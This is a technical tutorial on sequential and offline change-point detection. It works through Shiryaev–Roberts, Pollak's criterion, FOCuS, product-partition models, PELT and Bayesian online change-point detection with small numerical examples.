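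The logarithmic bound depends less on independence than the exact theorem does. In 1998, Tze Leung Lai extended the bound to dependent data for which the average log-likelihood ratio per observation converges to a constant. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) explains that exact optimality holds for some dependent processes if both the delay and the time to false alarm are measured in accumulated divergence instead of clock time. This is a different goal, since operators usually care about clock time.

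### Shiryaev's Bayesian formulation

In papers published in 1961 and 1963, the Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev treated the change-point as random. He gave it a geometric prior, so if the change has not yet happened, it happens at the next observation with probability ρ. With this prior, one can define the probability of a false alarm and average the delay over all possible change-points. Among rules with a false-alarm probability of at most α, the one with the smallest average delay raises the alarm when the posterior probability that the change has happened passes a threshold. A threshold of 95% keeps the probability of a false alarm to 5% or less, provided that the prior and the distributions before and after the change are correct.

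The posterior is easy to update. Let Λₜ = g(Xₜ)/f(Xₜ) be the likelihood ratio of the latest observation and Oₜ the odds that the change has happened. Then

$$O_t=\frac{O_{t-1}+\rho}{1-\rho}\,\Lambda_t,\qquad O_0=0$$

The fraction allows for the possibility that the change has just occurred. With ρ = 0.01, the posterior probability on the twelve-number stream is 0.8% after the sixth observation, 24% after the ninth and 78% after the twelfth, so a 95% threshold would not have raised an alarm.

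Many analysts have no basis for choosing ρ. Dividing the odds by ρ and letting ρ shrink to zero removes it and leaves

$$R_t=(1+R_{t-1})\,\Lambda_t,\qquad R_0=0$$

This is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, named partly after S. W. Roberts, who studied it in a 1966 comparison of control charts. Rₜ is the sum of the likelihood ratios for the data from each possible starting point onward, whereas the CUSUM keeps only the largest of those terms. On the twelve numbers, R reaches 332, of which the true starting point, the seventh observation, contributes e^4.8 ≈ 122.

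This procedure's false alarm rate is unusually easy to control. Under the baseline, a likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so the average of R rises by exactly 1 per observation. The average value of R at a false alarm therefore equals the mean time to false alarm. Since R must reach the threshold A to raise an alarm, that mean time is at least A, whatever the distributions. Recent e-detectors build on the same property. For normal data and a shift of one standard deviation, overshoot makes the true mean time about 1.8 times A, so a threshold of about 187 gives the same mean time to false alarm as the CUSUM with h = 4. On the twelve numbers, both raise the alarm at the twelfth observation.

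### Pollak's criterion

In 1985 Moshe Pollak proposed a measure that is less pessimistic than Lorden's:

$$\sup_{\nu\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}_\nu\bigl[T-\nu\mid T>\nu\bigr]$$

Pollak's measure of detection delay takes the worst change-point but averages over the histories that have not yet raised an alarm. This lets the analyst guard against bad timing without assuming that the data before the change were also as unhelpful as possible. The measure also has a Bayesian interpretation. According to *Minimax Optimality of Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure for Quickest Drift Change Detection* (2016), an analyst who refuses to choose a prior for the change-point and guards against the worst one arrives at Pollak's measure.

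Bartroff and Tartakovsky cite a 2009 comparison in which the CUSUM had a shorter average delay than the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure for early changes and a longer one for late changes. The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R starts at zero and takes a while to reach its usual level, so an immediate change takes longer to detect. Pollak's criterion penalises this early delay. A head start, which sets R₀ to some positive r, shortens the early delays until they match the late ones, but at a given threshold it also lowers the mean time to false alarm by roughly r observations.

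| Criterion | Change-point | Data before the change | Best procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorden | Worst case | Worst case | CUSUM, exactly |
| Pollak | Worst case | Average, given no alarm yet | Shiryaev–Roberts with a head start, very nearly for large γ |
| Shiryaev | Average over a geometric prior | Average | Threshold on the posterior probability, exactly |
| Distant change, after many false alarms | Far in the future | Average | Shiryaev–Roberts from zero, restarted after each alarm, exactly |

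The last row most naturally describes the situation of an operator who restarts the detector after each false alarm and expects a change perhaps years away. The choice seldom matters much, because the leading term of the delay is log γ / D for both the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts procedures, and their delays differ by a number of observations that stays bounded as γ grows.

Pollak's problem has gone without an exact solution for much longer than Lorden's did. Pollak started R at a random value, drawn from the distribution that R settles into under the baseline while it remains below the threshold. He proved that the difference between the resulting delay and the best possible delay goes to zero as γ grows. *On optimality of the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure for detecting a change in distribution* (2009) gave a counterexample in which a well-chosen fixed starting value gives a shorter delay than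 the random one and is exactly optimal.

No general treatment existed until Tajer's *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026). Tajer describes a rule by the probability that it is still running after each possible history. For a fixed limit on the delay, finding the longest achievable mean time to false alarm is then a linear optimisation problem, and a search finds the smallest limit that allows a mean time of γ. The solution resembles the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion, but a term that may vary over time replaces the constant 1, and the threshold may vary too.

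One of Tajer's examples has an exact answer. A binary observation equals 1 with probability 1/4 before the change and 1/2 after it, and γ is 2. The best rule stops at every 1 and at each 0 with probability 1/3. It therefore stops with probability 1/2 per observation before the change and 2/3 after it, for a delay of 1.5. No Shiryaev–Roberts procedure with a constant threshold has a delay below 2, whatever its head start. The example settles a theoretical question, but a false alarm every second observation is useless in practice. In Tajer's numerical results for normal data at γ = 10, the best head-started procedure is within about 2% of the computed optimum, so practitioners have little reason to switch.

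### When the new distribution is unknown

All of these procedures need g, and a wrong guess can delay detection by more than a few observations. If a CUSUM is designed for a shift of μ₁ standard deviations and the actual shift is μ, its sum grows on average by μ₁(μ − μ₁/2) per observation, compared with μ²/2 for a correctly tuned one. With μ₁ = 1 and μ = 0.6, the rates are 0.10 and 0.18, so for large γ the delay is 1.8 times as long. At μ = 0.5 the sum has no upward drift, and below that it drifts downwards, so an alarm depends on random fluctuations.

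The generalized likelihood ratio replaces the guess with an estimate. It maximises over the size of the shift as well as over the starting point. For normal data with baseline mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the statistic is

$$G_t=\max_{1\le j\le t}\frac{\bigl(X_j+\dots+X_t\bigr)^2}{2\,(t-j+1)}$$

On the twelve numbers, the statistic that estimates the size of the shift reaches 5.07, with the change placed at the seventh observation and an estimated mean of 1.3. The CUSUM, which assumed a mean of 1, reached 4.8. The higher value doesn't by itself mean faster detection, because estimating the shift also fits noise, so the threshold has to be higher to keep the same rate of false alarms.

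A bad guess at the size of the shift multiplies the delay, but Lorden showed in 1971 that estimating it from the data adds nothing to first order. The delay is still log γ divided by the divergence for the shift that actually occurs. More precise approximations put the extra evidence needed at about ½ log log γ plus a constant. The growing term is 1.0 nats at γ = 1,000 and 1.3 at a million, which adds only about two to three observations for a shift of one standard deviation.

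A mixture averages the likelihood ratio over possible shifts instead of maximising it. Suppose the analyst runs Shiryaev–Roberts statistics for ten shifts and averages them. The expected value of the average still rises by 1 per observation under the baseline, so the same false-alarm guarantee holds. The average must reach A by the time any one of the ten reaches 10A, so the mixture needs at most log 10 = 2.3 nats of extra evidence. The mixture can also be continuous. If the possible shifts follow a standard normal distribution, the last six of the twelve numbers provide 3.4 nats of evidence, against 4.8 for an analyst who knew that the mean would rise to 1. The difference of 1.4 nats is the evidence from about three observations, but the mixture also covers decreases.

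Lorden and Pollak proposed a cheaper alternative in 2005 and 2008, which scores each observation using a shift estimated only from earlier ones.

### FOCuS

For decades, the generalized likelihood ratio was slow to compute. Page's recursion doesn't work for it because each possible starting point of the change has its own best-fitting shift, so a direct calculation has to compare all the starting points again after every new observation.

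Romano, Eckley and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM Statistics*, removed this obstacle without approximating. Their algorithm, FOCuS, runs Page's recursion for all shifts at once by treating the CUSUM as a function of the assumed shift μ:

$$Q_t(\mu)=\max\Bigl(0,\;Q_{t-1}(\mu)+\mu\bigl(X_t-\tfrac{\mu}{2}\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Each starting point contributes one quadratic in μ, and Qₜ is their maximum at each μ. A new observation adds the same amount to every existing quadratic at a given μ. A quadratic that is below some other one at every μ will therefore stay below, and the algorithm can permanently delete its starting point. After the twelfth number in the example, only three starting points remain for an increase, at the seventh, ninth and twelfth observations. The seventh is best for assumed shifts up to 2.1, the ninth from there to about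 2.7, and the twelfth from there to 3.2.

The survivors correspond to corners of the convex hull of the running sum plotted against time. When nothing has changed, the running sum is a random walk, and the average number of corners for shifts in one direction is at most log t + 1 after t observations, which is fewer than 15 after a million. The version that also estimates the baseline mean processed a million observations in under a second on an ordinary computer.

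Romano and colleagues compared FOCuS with a set of ten CUSUMs tuned to different shifts, with both methods set to a mean time to false alarm of a million observations. The ten CUSUMs detected a change slightly faster when the shift matched one of their settings, because they could use a lower threshold, and more slowly when it fell between or outside those settings. With twenty CUSUMs, the differences were small. A well-chosen set of CUSUMs can therefore detect changes almost as quickly as FOCuS, and the main advantage of FOCuS is that the operator doesn't have to choose which shifts to tune for.

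Not knowing the baseline mean also makes changes harder to detect. In the same study, continuously updating an estimate of the mean from the stream worked much better than fixing it from a small training sample. But when the training sample was about as long as the stream before the change, the fixed estimate was better at catching very small shifts.

*focus and focus-cpt* (Romano, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes software that extends the method to counts, proportions, changes in variance, autoregressive data and data with no assumed distribution. The software can also monitor several streams together, but the computation per observation then grows roughly as (log n)^d for d streams after n observations. At a million observations, (log n)^d is about 190 for two streams and 500,000 for five, so with five streams most of the saving over a direct search is lost.

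## Bayesian segmentation of a finished series with product-partition models

The CUSUM and the best split in Page's offline test each estimate the time of a change as a single position, without attaching a probability to it. Bayesian methods for a finished series give a probability to every possible position. Herman Chernoff and Shelemyahu Zacks took this approach in 1964 to estimate the current mean of a normal series whose mean occasionally changes. The full calculation was laborious, so they also worked out a simpler version that allows at most one change. A. F. M. Smith's 1975 paper in *Biometrika* set out the single-change problem more generally. The analyst gives each position a prior probability, multiplies it by the probability of the data if the change came there, and rescales the products so that they sum to one.

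### The Bayes factor for a cut

The probability of the data depends on the means before and after the change, which the analyst doesn't know. The Bayesian solution is to average the likelihood over a prior distribution for each mean, as the mixture method does for a shift of unknown size. Fearnhead (2006), in *Exact and efficient Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint problems*, gives the result for normal data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the mean of each block has a standard normal prior, a block of k values with sum s and sum of squares q has the density

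$$f(\text{block})=(2\pi)^{-k/2}\,(k+1)^{-1/2}\exp\Bigl\{-\tfrac12\Bigl(q-\frac{s^2}{k+1}\Bigr)\Bigr\}$$

The Bayes factor for a cut is the density of the series with the cut divided by its density without one. The powers of 2π and the sums of squares cancel, so a block of k values with sum s contributes only (k + 1)^(−1/2) exp(s²/(2(k + 1))). The twelve numbers sum to 7.1, which gives 1.93 for the uncut series. A cut after the sixth value leaves blocks that sum to −0.7 and 7.8, which contribute 0.391 and 29.2. The product of these contributions is 11.4, so the Bayes factor is 11.4/1.93 = 5.9 in favour of the cut.

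| Cut after value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes factor against no cut | 0.74 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 | **5.9** | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

The correct position, after the sixth value, has clearly the highest Bayes factor, but the 5.9 applies only if the analyst knew where to look. If the eleven positions are equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor for one change somewhere is the average of the row, which is only 1.8. If there was exactly one change, the probability is 31% that it came after the sixth value and 64% that it came somewhere from the fifth to the eighth.

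Whether the cut is more probable than no cut also depends on how common changes are. Suppose that a change occurs in each of the eleven gaps with probability p, independently of the others. The prior odds of a single cut after the sixth value, against no cut, are then p/(1 − p). With p = 0.2, the posterior odds are 5.9/4, or about 1.5, so the cut is more probable. With p = 0.1, they are 5.9/9, or 0.66, so the uncut series is more probable. The two are equally probable when p is about 0.14.

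### Barry and Hartigan's product partitions

Yi-Ching Yao extended the analysis to any number of changes in 1984, using the same constant probability p in each gap. Barry and Hartigan (1992), in *Product Partition Models for Change Point Problems*, put this into a more general form. They treat the set of change-points as a random partition, which cuts the series into blocks of consecutive observations. The prior probability of a partition is a product with one factor for each block, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one:

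$$P(\text{partition})=\frac1K\prod_{\text{blocks}}c(\text{block})$$

The factor c, called the cohesion of the block, expresses how strongly the analyst expects those observations to belong together before seeing their values. Loschi and Cruz (2001), in *An analysis of the influence of some prior specifications*, write Yao's prior in this form. A block of k observations has cohesion p(1 − p)^(k−1), because it contains k − 1 gaps without a change and is followed by a gap with one. The last block has no change after it, so its cohesion is (1 − p)^(k−1).

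The model also assumes that, given the partition, the blocks are independent of one another. The density of the data is therefore a product over blocks too. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior is proportional to the prior times this density:

$$P(\text{partition}\mid\text{data})\;\propto\;\prod_{\text{blocks}}c(\text{block})\,f(\text{block})$$

The posterior over partitions is also a product with one factor per block, so conditioning on the data only replaces each cohesion c with an updated cohesion c* = c × f.

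The product form matters because the number of partitions is enormous. A series of n observations has n − 1 gaps, each cut or uncut, and hence 2^(n−1) partitions. Twelve numbers have 2,048, and a series of 4,050 has a number of partitions that runs to 1,219 digits. But twelve numbers contain only 78 different blocks, and 4,050 contain about 8 million. A forward recursion combines the block factors without listing the partitions. Let A_j be the total weight of all partitions of the first j observations, and c*_ij the updated cohesion of the block from observation i + 1 to observation j. The last block must begin somewhere, so

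$$A_0=1,\qquad A_j=\sum_{i=0}^{j-1}A_i\,c^*_{ij}$$

A backward recursion does the same from the other end, with B_i as the total weight of all partitions of the observations after i:

$$B_n=1,\qquad B_i=\sum_{j=i+1}^{n}c^*_{ij}\,B_j$$

Every partition with a cut after observation t consists of a partition of the observations up to t and a partition of those after it. The probability of a change there is therefore A_t B_t / A_n. The probability that the partition contains the block from i+1 to j is A_i c*_ij B_j / A_n. Adams and MacKay later turned a forward recursion of this kind into an online method in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007).

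With p = 0.1 and the same standard normal prior as before, the twelve numbers give these probabilities:

| Change after value | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior probability | 8% | 9% | 8% | 10% | 12% | **28%** | 12% | 12% | 6% | 6% | 6% |

The most probable partition is the uncut series, at 22%, followed by the single cut after the sixth value, at 15%. At least one change is still more likely than not, because the partitions that contain one have a combined probability of 78%. Most of that comes from the prior, which already put the probability of at least one change at 69%. Twelve noisy observations are too few to outweigh a firm prior in either direction, and with p = 0.01 the posterior probability that nothing changed is about 83%.

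The model also estimates the mean at each observation by averaging the estimates from all blocks that contain it, weighted by the probability of each block. With p = 0.1, the estimate is 0.14 at the first value, 0.32 at the sixth, 0.65 at the seventh and 0.89 at the twelfth. The jump from the sixth to the seventh is much smaller than the one between the two block averages, −0.12 and 1.3, because many of the partitions in the average have no cut there.

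Barry and Hartigan proved that, with suitable cohesions, one can approximately recover the true partition from a long enough series. The model assumes that blocks are independent, which is restrictive because a new level often depends on the old one. *Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (Comitti, dos Santos and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this assumption by letting each block's parameters evolve from those of the previous block.

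### Normal means with unknown noise

In the example, the analyst knew the noise level and chose both p and the prior for the block means. Barry and Hartigan's 1993 paper, *A Bayesian Analysis for Change Point Problems*, handles normal data when all of these are uncertain. Erdman and Emerson describe the method and their software for it in *bcp* (2007).

The mean of a block of k observations has a normal prior with variance σ₀²/k around a common centre. A short block must therefore differ more from the centre than a long one to be worth separating, which makes sense because a long block contains enough data to reveal a small shift. The change probability p has a uniform prior between 0 and a limit γ. The ratio w = σ²/(σ² + σ₀²), where σ² is the noise variance, is smaller when changes are larger relative to the noise, and has a uniform prior between 0 and a limit λ. Choosing a small γ means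 assuming that changes are few, and choosing a small λ means assuming that they are large. The software sets both limits to 0.2 by default, and this value of λ makes σ₀ at least twice the noise standard deviation.

An exact calculation takes time proportional to n³, so the software uses Gibbs sampling, a random search that visits partitions in proportion to their posterior probability. It starts with no cuts and goes through the gaps in order. At each gap it computes the odds of a cut, given the data and the current state of all the other gaps, and inserts or removes the cut at random with those odds:

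$$\frac{\int_0^{\gamma}p^{b}(1-p)^{n-b-1}dp}{\int_0^{\gamma}p^{b-1}(1-p)^{n-b}dp}\;\times\;\frac{\int_0^{\lambda}w^{b/2}(W_1+B_1w)^{-(n-1)/2}dw}{\int_0^{\lambda}w^{(b-1)/2}(W_0+B_0w)^{-(n-1)/2}dw}$$

Here b is the number of blocks without the cut. W₀ and W₁ are the within-block sums of squares without and with the cut, and in this formula B₀ and B₁ are the corresponding between-block sums of squares. The first ratio is the prior odds of one more change, and the second is the evidence from the data.

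For the twelve numbers, if the current partition has no cuts, the first ratio for a cut after the sixth value is 0.071 and the second is about 99. Their product gives odds of 7 to 1, so the sampler inserts the cut with a probability of 87%. The second ratio is far larger than the earlier Bayes factor of 5.9, mainly because the method now estimates the noise from the data. Within each half, the values have a standard deviation of only about 0.5, although the true figure is 1. On a series this short, scatter that is low by chance can make a change look much more certain than it is.

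After each pass through the series, the software records the partition and its block means. By default it discards the first 50 passes and keeps the next 500. The change probability at a position is the share of the kept partitions with a cut there, and the smoothed mean is the average of the block means at that position. If the 500 partitions were independent, a probability of 28% would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. Successive partitions resemble one another, so the actual standard error is larger.

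According to Loschi and Cruz, the 1993 paper compared its estimates with those from Chernoff and Zacks's method, Yao's method and the Schwarz criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter. The paper reported that its own estimates were more accurate when the data contained outliers, and that Yao's method was usually slower. Loschi and Cruz dispute the claim about speed. In their analysis of two Brazilian stock indexes, Yao's method was usually faster and gave similar estimates.

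Erdman and Emerson simulated 1,000 series of 60 observations from each of the paper's 20 test patterns and measured the squared error of the estimated means. Barry and Hartigan's method had a smaller average error than circular binary segmentation on 15 patterns and than a least-squares search on 18. Its advantage was greatest with short blocks, such as ten blocks of six observations whose means alternate between 0 and 2. When the mean never changed, both other methods did better. Squared error somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because averaging over partitions is designed to keep that error low. The results are weaker evidence about which method best locates the changes.

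### Fearnhead's exact simulation

A sampler that alters one gap at a time may take a long time to explore the partitions, and it can be hard to tell when it has run for long enough. In 1995 Peter Green analysed British coal-mining disasters with a different sampler from Barry and Hartigan's, and stopped it too soon. The distribution he reported for the number of changes was wrong, and he corrected it in 2003 with a run 25 times as long.

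Fearnhead showed how to avoid the problem by drawing whole partitions directly from the posterior, using only quantities from the backward recursion. The first cut comes after observation t with probability c*₀ₜBₜ/B₀. Given a cut there, the next one comes after observation u with probability c*ₜᵤBᵤ/Bₜ, and so on to the end of the series. For the twelve numbers with p = 0.1, a draw has a 22% chance of having no cuts and a 19% chance of having its first cut after the sixth value. In the latter case, there is a 78% chance of no further cut. The draws are independent, so there is no need to judge whether a sampler has converged.

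Fearnhead tested the method on 4,050 readings from a probe lowered into a borehole, where a jump in the signal marks a new layer of rock. Drawing 10,000 partitions took 26 seconds. He estimated that a sampler designed for this type of problem would take about a hundred times as long to give the same information. The exact recursion takes time proportional to n², but most terms in its sums are negligible once the data make an earlier change almost certain. Dropping them cut the average sum from 2,025 terms to 222 and left the logarithm of the total probability correct to four decimal places.

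An exact calculation can still give poor results if the model is wrong. The partitions of the borehole data had many more layers than was realistic, because the signal drifts within a layer and a model with a constant level in each block can fit that drift only by adding jumps. The results became more plausible when Fearnhead let the level vary within each block.

Fearnhead analysed the 191 coal-mining disasters with two priors for the accident rate in a block, one of them extremely wide. The choice of prior had a large effect on the number of changes but, given that number, almost no effect on their positions. A wide prior puts most of its probability on values that the data rule out, which lowers the marginal likelihood once for each block. It therefore penalises every additional change, even if an analyst chose it to be neutral. On the twelve numbers, widening the prior for the block means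 from a standard deviation of 1 to 10 reduces the Bayes factor for the cut after the sixth value from 5.9 to 1.2. At a standard deviation of 100 it is 0.12, which favours no cut.

### Binary segmentation and PELT

Many analysts want a single partition without probabilities. Binary segmentation, which Sen and Srivastava proposed in 1975, finds the best single cut by comparing the averages on either side. If the difference is large enough relative to its standard error, the method cuts there and repeats the search within each part until no cut passes the test.

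The method is fast, but it can miss a short block in the middle of a long one. Consider 20 observations at exactly 0, then 5 at 2 and another 20 at 0, with an assumed noise standard deviation of 1. The best single cut separates averages of 0 and 0.4, a difference of only 1.3 standard errors, so the search stops without making a cut. Circular binary segmentation, which Olshen and Venkatraman published in 2004, compares each possible inner stretch with everything outside it. The five raised values differ from the rest by 4.2 standard errors. Neither version is guaranteed to find the best overall partition, because neither revisits earlier cuts.

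Penalized-cost methods define the best partition by a formula. Each block has a cost, such as the squared error around its average, and each change adds a penalty β. The minimum total cost for the first t observations satisfies

$$C_t=\min_{0\le s<t}\bigl\{C_s+\text{cost}(s+1,\dots,t)+\beta\bigr\},\qquad C_0=-\beta$$

This is the forward recursion, except that it keeps the best partition instead of summing the weights of all partitions. Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley made it faster in 2012 with PELT (pruned exact linear time). If the minimum cost up to s plus the cost of the block from s + 1 to t is at least C_t, then a last change at t is at least as good as one at s for every later endpoint, because splitting a block never raises its squared error. PELT can therefore delete s permanently, much as FOCuS deletes starting points. The computing time grows linearly with n if changes occur at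 a steady rate, but its growth can be close to quadratic if they are rare.

On the twelve numbers, a cut after the sixth value lowers the squared error from 8.3 to 2.3. A common penalty, 2 log n, is 5.0, so the method makes this cut and no other. It would return the same partition for any penalty between 2.3 and 6.0, and no cut for a larger one. The penalty serves the same purpose as the prior on the number of changes, but the output doesn't show that the neighbouring positions are also plausible. Squared error is also sensitive to outliers, so the method may put an extreme value in a block of its own. *Multipartition model for multiple change point identification* (2021) cites Fearnhead and Rigaill, who addressed this by replacing squared error with a biweight loss, which stops growing beyond a certain distance.

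Results for a real series can vary considerably with the method and its settings. Erdman and Emerson analysed 103 quarterly values of the US real interest rate, from 1961 to 1986. Bai and Perron's least-squares search, with a penalty for extra changes, cut the series in 1972, 1979, 1981 and 1982, while circular binary segmentation produced only three blocks. Barry and Hartigan's method also detected the first three of the least-squares cuts and gave the 1982 cut a visible but lower probability. Bai and Perron themselves had required at least 15 quarters in every block, and their published cuts are in 1966, 1972 and 1980. Erdman and Emerson also adjusted the Bayesian analysis, lowering the limit on p from the default of 0.2 to 0.1 in their code for this series.

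## Bayesian online change-point detection

The backward recursion and the Gibbs sampler both need a finished series, but the forward recursion uses only the data observed so far. In 2007 two pairs of researchers turned it into an online method, Adams and MacKay in Cambridge and Fearnhead and Liu (2007) in Lancaster. Neither Adams and MacKay's paper nor Fearnhead and Liu's *Online Inference for Multiple Changepoint Problems* cites the other. After each observation, both methods give a probability for every possible time of the latest change-point, under Barry and Hartigan's assumption that the data divide into independent blocks.

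### Run length and hazard

Adams and MacKay describe the state of the stream by its run length, r, the time since the last change-point. With each observation, r either grows by one or drops to zero. After four observations, it can be any whole number from 0 to 4. If r = 4, the distribution has not changed since the start. If r = 2, the third observation was the first from the current distribution. If r = 0, the current run ended with the fourth observation, so the fifth will come from a new distribution.

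The prior for change-points takes the form of a hazard, the probability that the current run ends at the next step. If P_gap(g) is the prior probability that a run lasts exactly g observations, the hazard is

$$H(\tau)=\frac{P_{\text{gap}}(g=\tau)}{\sum_{t=\tau}^{\infty}P_{\text{gap}}(g=t)}$$

Suppose a run is equally likely to last one, two, three or four observations. Its hazard is 1/4 at the first observation, 1/3 at the second if it survives the first, 1/2 at the third and 1 at the fourth. A rising hazard suits a part that wears out. If run lengths instead follow a geometric distribution with mean λ, the hazard is 1/λ at every observation, and the prior is the same as Yao's, with constant change probability p = 1/λ. Adams and MacKay use a constant hazard in all their examples.

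The paper indexes the hazard function inconsistently, which matters when the hazard varies with run length. The equation for the prior applies H(r + 1) to a run of length r, but the listing of the algorithm applies H(r). The equation is right, and code that follows the listing makes every run one observation longer than the analyst specified.

The method also needs an initial probability distribution over run lengths. If a change-point came just before the first observation, as when somebody watches a game from the beginning, the initial run length is zero with probability one. If the observations begin partway through a run, Adams and MacKay give each possible initial run length a probability proportional to the prior probability that a run lasts longer than that length.

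### One step of the algorithm

Between observations, the algorithm stores a weight for each possible run length r, which is the joint probability of that run length and the data so far. When the observation xₜ arrives, the algorithm first computes, for each r, the predictive density π⁽ʳ⁾ that the model assigns to xₜ if only the last r observations came from the current distribution. For r = 0 there are no such observations, so the density comes from the prior alone.

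Each run then has two possible futures. It may grow by one observation, which gives

$$P(r_t=r+1,\,x_{1:t})=P(r_{t-1}=r,\,x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\;\bigl(1-H(r+1)\bigr)$$

or it may end, in which case its weight goes to run length zero, together with the weight from all the other runs that end:

$$P(r_t=0,\,x_{1:t})=\sum_{r}P(r_{t-1}=r,\,x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\;H(r+1)$$

Dividing all the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. The sum is the probability of the data so far, taking all possible partitions into account.

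These equations are the forward recursion in another form. The density of a block is the product of the predictive probabilities of its observations, each given the ones before it. When a block gains an observation, the algorithm therefore only has to multiply the block's density by one more factor, without going back to the old data.

What it does need is a summary of each run. For normal data with known noise, the count and the sum of the observations are enough, and statisticians call such summaries sufficient statistics. After each observation the algorithm adds the new value to every run's sum and starts an empty summary for run length zero. Gundersen, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Active multi-fidelity Bayesian online changepoint detection*, give the predictive distribution for this case. With unit noise and a normal prior for the mean, centred on zero with variance v, a run of r observations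 with sum s predicts a normal value with

$$\text{mean}=\frac{s}{r+1/v},\qquad \text{variance}=1+\frac{1}{r+1/v}$$

For other kinds of data, only the predictive formula in the code has to change, an advantage that Adams and MacKay emphasise. For coin flips with a uniform prior on the probability of heads, the predictive probability of a head is (heads + 1)/(r + 2).

In the last part of the step, the algorithm forecasts the next observation. It makes a prediction for each run length and averages these predictions, weighting each by the probability of its run length.

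### The stream 0, 0, 4, 4

This example applies the method to a stream of four numbers, which is short enough to follow by hand. The noise has a standard deviation of 1, the prior for each mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 9, and the hazard is 0.1. The run length starts at zero.

| After observation | Value | Run length 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 90% | | | |
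| 2 | 0 | 10% | 4.2% | 85.8% | | |
| 3 | 4 | 10% | **72.0%** | 2.3% | 15.7% | |
| 4 | 4 | 10% | 2.4% | **85.4%** | 0.7% | 1.4% |

The third observation, 4, shifts most of the probability to a new run. Just before it arrives, run length 2 has 85.8% of the probability. A run of two zeros predicts a value near 0 with a variance of 1.47, so the density at 4 is only 0.0014. A run of length 0 has no observations yet and predicts from the prior, with a variance of 10, so its density at 4 is 0.057, about 39 times as high. Multiplying each density by the probability of its run length gives 0.00567 for the new run, 0.00124 for the run of length 2 and 0.00018 for the run of length 1. The new run therefore has 80% of the total. It continues with a probability of 0.9, so run length 1 ends up with the 72% shown in the table.

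The fourth value is also 4, close to the prediction of about 3.6 for a run that began with the third value. The probability of that run, now of length 2, rises to 85%, and the probability that nothing has changed falls to 1.4%. If the fourth value had been 0, the probability of no change would have risen to 52%, because the third value would have looked more like an outlier.

The forecasts follow the change quickly. The predicted next value is 0 after two observations, 2.8 after three and 3.4 after four, whereas the plain average of the four numbers is 2.0. The forecast's standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 2.1 after the third value, because the algorithm has little data about the new level, and then falls to 1.9. Gundersen and colleagues compare the method to an exponentially weighted moving average that estimates its weights from the data. In the last forecast, the weights on the four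 values, from oldest to newest, are 0.3%, 0.6%, 41% and 43%, with the rest on the prior mean.

With a lower hazard, the algorithm needs more evidence before it favors a change. If the hazard is 0.01 instead of 0.1, run length 1 has only 28% of the probability after the third value. The change becomes the most probable explanation after the fourth value, when run length 2 reaches 82%.

### Why run length zero never responds

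The first column of the table, the probability of run length zero, is 10% in every row. The third value is a jump of four standard deviations, but the probability is the same as after a value of exactly 0.

This follows directly from the recursion. With a constant hazard H, the weight of run length zero is H times the sum of all the terms P(rₜ₋₁ = r, x₁:ₜ₋₁)π⁽ʳ⁾. The growing runs together have a weight of 1 − H times the same sum. Dividing by the total cancels the sum and leaves

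$$P(r_t=0\mid x_{1:t})=H$$

whatever the data. A run length of zero means that the run ends after the current observation, so no value from the next run has arrived yet, and the algorithm has nothing to go on but the prior. The first evidence for a change appears one step later, at run length 1.

The event "the run length is zero" looks like the definition of a change, so its probability is easy to misinterpret. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) describes it as the probability of a change-point at time t, and says of a plot from Adams and MacKay's paper that the run length drops to zero when this probability gets close to one. In Adams and MacKay's examples the hazard is 1/250 or 1/1000, so the probability always stays at 0.4% or 0.1%, and an alarm with a threshold of 50% would never go off.

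When the hazard varies with run length, the probability of run length zero is an average of the hazards for the possible current runs. It therefore reflects how old the run probably is, which makes it a poor indicator of a change. For a part that wears out, the hazard is low when the run is young, so the probability of run length zero goes down just after a change.

Some versions of the method avoid the problem by counting differently. Fearnhead and Liu track the time of the last change before the current observation, so their newest segment already contains that observation. Their recursion applies the hazard first and the predictive probability second. On the four numbers, the probability that the third value began a new segment is 80% after the third value and 95% after the fourth. These are the figures in the table, leaving out the fixed 10%, divided by 0.9, so the two papers do the same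 calculation but stop at different points in the cycle. Gundersen and colleagues, who include Adams, leave the current observation out of the run length. In their version, run length zero has the 80% probability, and a threshold on it would work. Anyone using an existing program needs to check which convention it follows.

### Turning probabilities into an alarm

The original algorithm outputs a distribution but no rule for when to act on it. Alami, Maillard and Feraud (2020) remark in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay* that, despite its name, the original algorithm "performs no detection at all".

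One option is to raise an alarm when the total probability of run lengths from 1 to some limit k passes a threshold. *BLAST* (2025), a method for streams of images, similarly treats probability concentrated at small run lengths as a sign of a recent change. At the start of a stream every run is short, so the total should leave out the run that began with the first observation. The threshold should also be well above the probability that the prior alone puts on short runs, which grows with k. With a hazard of 1/250 and k = 10, that probability is about 4%, so very little evidence would push the total past a threshold of 5%.

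Another option is to track the most probable run length and raise an alarm when it suddenly falls. For the four numbers, it is 1, 2, 1 and then 2, so the alarm comes at the third observation. This rule needs no threshold, but it compares individual run lengths, and when the exact position of a change is unclear, the probability of that change is split among several of them.

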